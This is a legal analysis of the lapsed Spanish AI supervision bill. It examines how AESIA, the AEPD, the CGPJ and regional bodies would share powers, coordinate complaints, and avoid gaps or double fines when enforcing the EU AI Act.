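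The delay covers biometric identification and categorisation in elections but not emotion recognition. Article 5.2(b) assigns emotion recognition to AESIA immediately, unless the use concerns migration, law enforcement or justice. If a party used cameras to measure how voters reacted to its messages, AESIA could supervise the system before the agency is reformed. That is hard to reconcile with Article 74(8) of the AI Act, which covers all biometric systems used for democratic purposes.

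It is unclear who would supervise the other election systems in the meantime. AESIA is the default supervisor for cases that the bill does not expressly cover. Read literally, this rule could put AESIA in charge of these systems from the first day, which would defeat the purpose of the delay and breach Article 74(8). Alternatively, the default rule could be read as not applying, because the bill does cover elections in a clause that has not yet taken effect. This reading preserves the delay but leaves these systems with no supervisor until the clause takes effect.

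The cabinet could try to fill the gap by naming the AEPD under Article 5.9. The AEPD meets the independence test, but the cabinet would be using a power in ordinary law to settle a matter that the bill treats as one for organic law. A party under investigation could challenge the appointment on that ground.

The gap would start to matter on 2 December 2027, when the high-risk duties begin, so it would not affect the municipal elections due in May 2027. A new bill could close the gap by naming the AEPD in the electoral law as supervisor until AESIA's reform takes effect.

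## How would the authorities coordinate where their powers overlap?

Many AI systems would have had two or more supervisors under the bill, because the AI Act applies alongside data protection, employment and product safety law. The government proposed several procedures for sharing information and avoiding contradictory decisions, but none is in force because the bill lapsed.

### From a complaint to a decision

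Under Article 9 of the text that the Congreso de los Diputados published, anyone with reason to suspect a breach of the AI Act can complain to the competent market surveillance authority. They would not need to work out which authority that is, because AESIA would run a single window for complaints and have 10 working days to pass each one to the right authority. For example, AESIA would keep a worker's complaint that her employer uses software to read staff's emotions during video calls, because it enforces the ban on emotion recognition at work. It would send a complaint about face recognition in a supermarket to the AEPD.

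The responsible authority could then ask for more information, inspect the system, order corrections, open a penalty case or close the file with reasons. The worker's complaint would not make her a party to any penalty case, and Article 9 sets no deadline for an answer. The revised draft required a decision on admissibility within three months and let complainants appeal if none came. The GDPR would also let her go to court if the AEPD neither handled her complaint nor reported on its progress within three months.

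Under Article 5.11, AESIA would have to consult any other surveillance authority whose interests or powers the decision might affect before deciding the case. In this case it would consult the AEPD, because the software processes workers' faces and voices, and the AEPD would have 10 working days to send its report. AESIA would not have to follow the report, because in Spanish administrative law a report is not binding unless a rule makes it so, and Article 5.11 does not. Ten working days is also very little time to assess an unfamiliar system, given that AESIA would have 18 months to finish a serious case.

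### A joint commission without binding powers

Article 8 would set up a joint commission where the market surveillance authorities, including regional ones, exchange information and good practice. AESIA would chair it and run its secretariat. The State Secretariat for Security would take part when the commission discussed terrorism, organised crime, public security or critical infrastructure.

The commission's decisions would not bind the CGPJ or independent administrative authorities such as the AEPD. Article 8.8 only tasks the commission with promoting uniform criteria by consensus for the remaining members, such as the DGSFP and the product regulators. The commission probably could not force any member to do anything.

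The bill has no other binding way to settle a dispute over competence. For example, a ferry company might read passengers' emotions at boarding to spot people travelling on false papers. The AEPD could call this migration control and claim the case, while AESIA could treat it as an ordinary commercial use. Each would have to ask for the other's report but could ignore it. The cabinet's power to name a supervisor under Article 5.9 would not clearly help, because it covers only situations the law does not expressly address. A court would probably decide, after the company appealed against a fine on the ground that the wrong authority had imposed it.

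In *La gobernanza de la inteligencia artificial* (2025), the constitutional lawyer Daniel Jove Villares found similar gaps in the first draft and thought it reasonable to fill them later through regulations, agreements between institutions and joint protocols. Those measures would work for routine cases, but a protocol is of little use once two authorities disagree about what it covers. AESIA and its ministry could not settle such a dispute, since neither may give the AEPD instructions. It would be simpler for the law itself to state which authority takes priority.

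Article 5.8 of the bill would also oblige AESIA to take over AI inspections and fines from any product regulator that reported lacking the technical, financial and human means to supervise AI, until that regulator reported that it had them. The toy regulator could keep checking for small parts and toxic paint while AESIA inspected a talking doll's software. Jove Villares argued that such substitutions should be occasional and short, because the AI Act requires the state to equip all its authorities properly. But the bill sets no time limit, and a regulator with a tight budget would have little reason to take the work back.

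The bill's first final provision could obstruct cooperation. It would keep AI systems for detecting tax fraud secret, including from bodies that do not administer taxes, where disclosure could compromise tax control. AEDAF, the Spanish association of tax advisers, warned in *Enmiendas al Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso* (2026) that this could shut out AESIA and the AEPD. A Spanish law cannot remove powers that the AI Act or the GDPR gives a supervisor, but the tax agency could cite the provision to delay an inspection.

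### The AEPD's objections and the government's response

In its report on the revised draft, the AEPD objected to much of the coordination system. It argued that an authority chosen for its independence could not depend on AESIA, which belongs to a ministry. The final bill at least partly met most of these objections.

| Subject | AEPD's objection to the revised draft | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
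| Technical assistance | AESIA could process cases and exercise official powers for the AEPD | AESIA may help with auxiliary tasks, and with official powers only if this does not affect independence or specialisation |
| Serious incidents | AESIA could adopt measures itself | AESIA may propose, promote or coordinate measures |
| Coordination | AESIA's coordination measures could bind independent authorities | AESIA encourages collaboration |
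| Reports on resources | Authorities would report to AESIA every year, or whenever it asked | Authorities report to the Commission every two years, through AESIA |
| Complaints | The single window was unclear, and anonymous reports had to go through AESIA | Single window with a 10-day limit; no separate AESIA channel for anonymous reports |
| Certification | The digital ministry could penalise the AEPD when it certified police or migration systems | Authorities acting as certifiers in these cases are exempt |
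| Preparation | The law would take effect the day after publication; the AEPD wanted at least six months | Unchanged |

The AEPD's weakest objection was to technical assistance. Assistance required an agreement, which the AEPD could decline to sign. It described the clause as if AESIA would take over whenever another authority lacked resources, but that rule was in a different clause, for product regulators, and the AEPD itself had noted that it did not apply to data protection agencies. The AEPD's objection on serious incidents was stronger, because two authorities with the power to order urgent measures could have given one company contradictory orders.

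The government did not grant the six months. The EU's postponement of the high-risk duties would have eased the problem, but AESIA and the AEPD would have had to enforce the bans from the first day.

They might also have had to do so without more money. The government's impact assessment for the revised draft predicted no effect on the budget, because other authorities could arrange for AESIA's existing staff to handle the more technical work. The AEPD replied that it would still have to deal with complaints, incidents, inspections, product withdrawals and public warnings. These tasks are real and its current staff already have other work, although the AEPD, like any agency, has an interest in a larger budget.

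The AEPD estimated that its role in the first draft would cost €3 million, for a new AI unit with 31 posts and 7 support posts. It asked for another €450,000 and 7 more posts for the additional powers in the revised draft. The €3 million, rather than the later €450,000, probably covered the police systems that the bill later moved to the CGPJ, since Jove Villares shows that the AEPD already had those systems in the first draft. The AEPD might therefore need less than it requested, but the CGPJ would need staff for the work it took over.

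### Two fines for the same software

The AEPD's president, Lorenzo Cotino, pointed out in *Jornada 18.11.2025. Transcripcion Lorenzo Cotino* (2026) that the agency's powers over personal data would not depend on the AI law. The AEPD could therefore stop the use of a system that AESIA had found compliant. Jove Villares recommends common criteria for several requirements that are similar in AI and data protection law, including data quality, human oversight and impact assessments.

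Where their powers overlap, AESIA and the AEPD could both fine the same company. If the employer in the earlier example has a worldwide turnover of €1 billion, Article 30 of the bill would allow AESIA to fine it up to 7% of that, or €70 million, for using a banned system. The AEPD could fine it up to 4%, or €40 million, for processing its workers' data unlawfully. The two fines could theoretically total €110 million, although both laws require each fine to be proportionate.

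Article 33 of the bill contains the Spanish rule against double punishment, which bars an authority from punishing conduct that another has already punished if the offender, the facts and the legal ground are all the same. Spanish lawyers usually understand the legal ground as the interest that a law protects. AESIA could argue that the AI Act keeps dangerous systems off the market, while the GDPR protects people's control over their data. If a court accepted this, Article 33 would not prevent a second fine. Under a separate rule in the same article, AESIA would impose only the penalty for the most serious breach when a single act breaks several provisions of the AI law.

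Article 50 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds Spanish authorities when they enforce EU law, also prohibits double punishment and is stricter on this point. The EU Court of Justice explained how the prohibition works in *bpost*, case C-117/20, in March 2022. Belgium's postal regulator had fined the postal company bpost €2.3 million over its system of discounts, and the competition authority then fined it €37.4 million over the same system. A Brussels court annulled the first fine, and bpost argued that that final judgment ruled out the second.

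The Court of Justice held that protection against being tried or punished twice depends on whether the company and the facts are the same, not on the interest each law protects. It nevertheless allowed two sets of proceedings, but only if the two laws pursue different legitimate aims and clear rules let a company foresee that both may apply. The authorities must also coordinate and act close together in time, and the combined penalties must match the seriousness of the offence.

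Once AESIA's decision against the employer was final, the AEPD could fine the employer for the same surveillance only if those conditions were met. The AEPD could still punish separate conduct, such as keeping the recordings for years or failing to secure them.

The bill only partly provides the coordination that *bpost* requires. AESIA would have to consult the AEPD and, under Article 31, take into account any fine that another authority had already imposed for the same conduct. The AEPD might not have to consult AESIA when acting under the GDPR, because Article 5.11 concerns surveillance authorities' decisions and may not cover the AEPD's other work. AESIA would publish all fines under the AI law within 15 working days of learning about them, so the AEPD would at least know about an earlier one. A new bill could fix this by requiring each authority to consult the other.

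### Town cameras and "nudification" apps

Two recent cases show the overlap. On 6 October 2026, the day the bill lapsed, the AEPD (2026) announced that it had warned two town councils about planned AI video surveillance. One project included face detection or recognition. The other would let staff search for people by clothing, hair, sex or age group, or starting from a photograph.

Neither council had started using its system. The AEPD issued the warnings under data protection law, which allows it to act before unlawful processing begins. It accepted that such technology can support public safety but told the councils that its availability does not justify using it. They need a specific purpose and must show that the system is necessary and proportionate.

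Under the bill, which authority supervised the AI would depend on how the councils used the cameras. If the local police used face recognition to find suspects, the CGPJ would supervise the system and the AEPD would supervise the data. If a council used it to keep banned visitors out of a sports centre, the AEPD would supervise both. A system bought for one purpose can easily be used for the other, and the two authorities might disagree about which purpose applied.

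The second case is the new ban on apps that create non-consensual sexual deepfakes. AESIA would enforce it by default under Article 5.9 of the bill. But the bill's Article 14, which defines the offence of using a prohibited system, lists only the bans in points (a) to (h) of Article 5(1) of the AI Act. The government wrote that list before the Omnibus added the new bans.

AESIA would therefore have been responsible for the ban without a clear power to fine anyone for breaking it, since Spanish law requires a statute to define each infringement. It could still have used its inspection powers to order an app off the market. A new bill could avoid the problem by referring to all the prohibitions in Article 5. For now, the AEPD can act under the GDPR when an image shows an identifiable person. AI-generated child abuse material may also go to the criminal courts, and Article 33 would then have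 required AESIA to suspend its proceedings until the courts had finished.

### Rights bodies, labour inspectors and regional authorities

Article 77 of the AI Act lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain the documentation on high-risk systems that they need for their work. AESIA's *Authorities protecting fundamental rights* named 36 such bodies in Spain in October 2025, including ombudsmen, equality and consumer bodies, the AEPD and the CGPJ. The list covers the regions unevenly, since five of the 36 are departments of the regional government of Murcia, one of them responsible for digital transformation, while several larger regions have far fewer.

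Under the bill, the bodies that protect fundamental rights would pass evidence of infringements to the responsible surveillance authority, which would send them evidence of risks to those rights. They would also have 10 working days to give an opinion if a high-risk system complied with the AI Act but still endangered fundamental rights. The Central Electoral Board is one of these bodies, so it could obtain documents about election software even though AESIA would supervise that software.

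The Labour Inspectorate is on the list too, but it would not be a market surveillance authority. It would have no seat of its own on the joint commission, and Article 5.11 would not require AESIA to consult it. This is a weakness in cases like the employer who reads workers' emotions, because the Inspectorate knows the workplace best and could open a third case under employment law.

Regions take part in supervision mainly through their own data protection agencies, which only Catalonia, the Basque Country and Andalusia have. Jove Villares explains that these agencies supervise regional and local administrations and anyone carrying out public functions for them, but not ordinary private companies. The Catalan agency would supervise Barcelona's city council if it used face recognition to spot banned visitors at a public swimming pool, while the AEPD would supervise a private gym that did the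 same.

He expected these agencies to have their largest role in policing, since Catalonia and the Basque Country have their own police forces. His example was RisCanvi, a Catalan tool that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending. He did not consider it an AI system under the Act, but thought the Catalan agency could supervise it if the region added AI. The bill would give that task to the CGPJ instead. Other regions could gain a role by creating independent data protection agencies, but these would supervise little beyond biometric systems in the regions' own public services.
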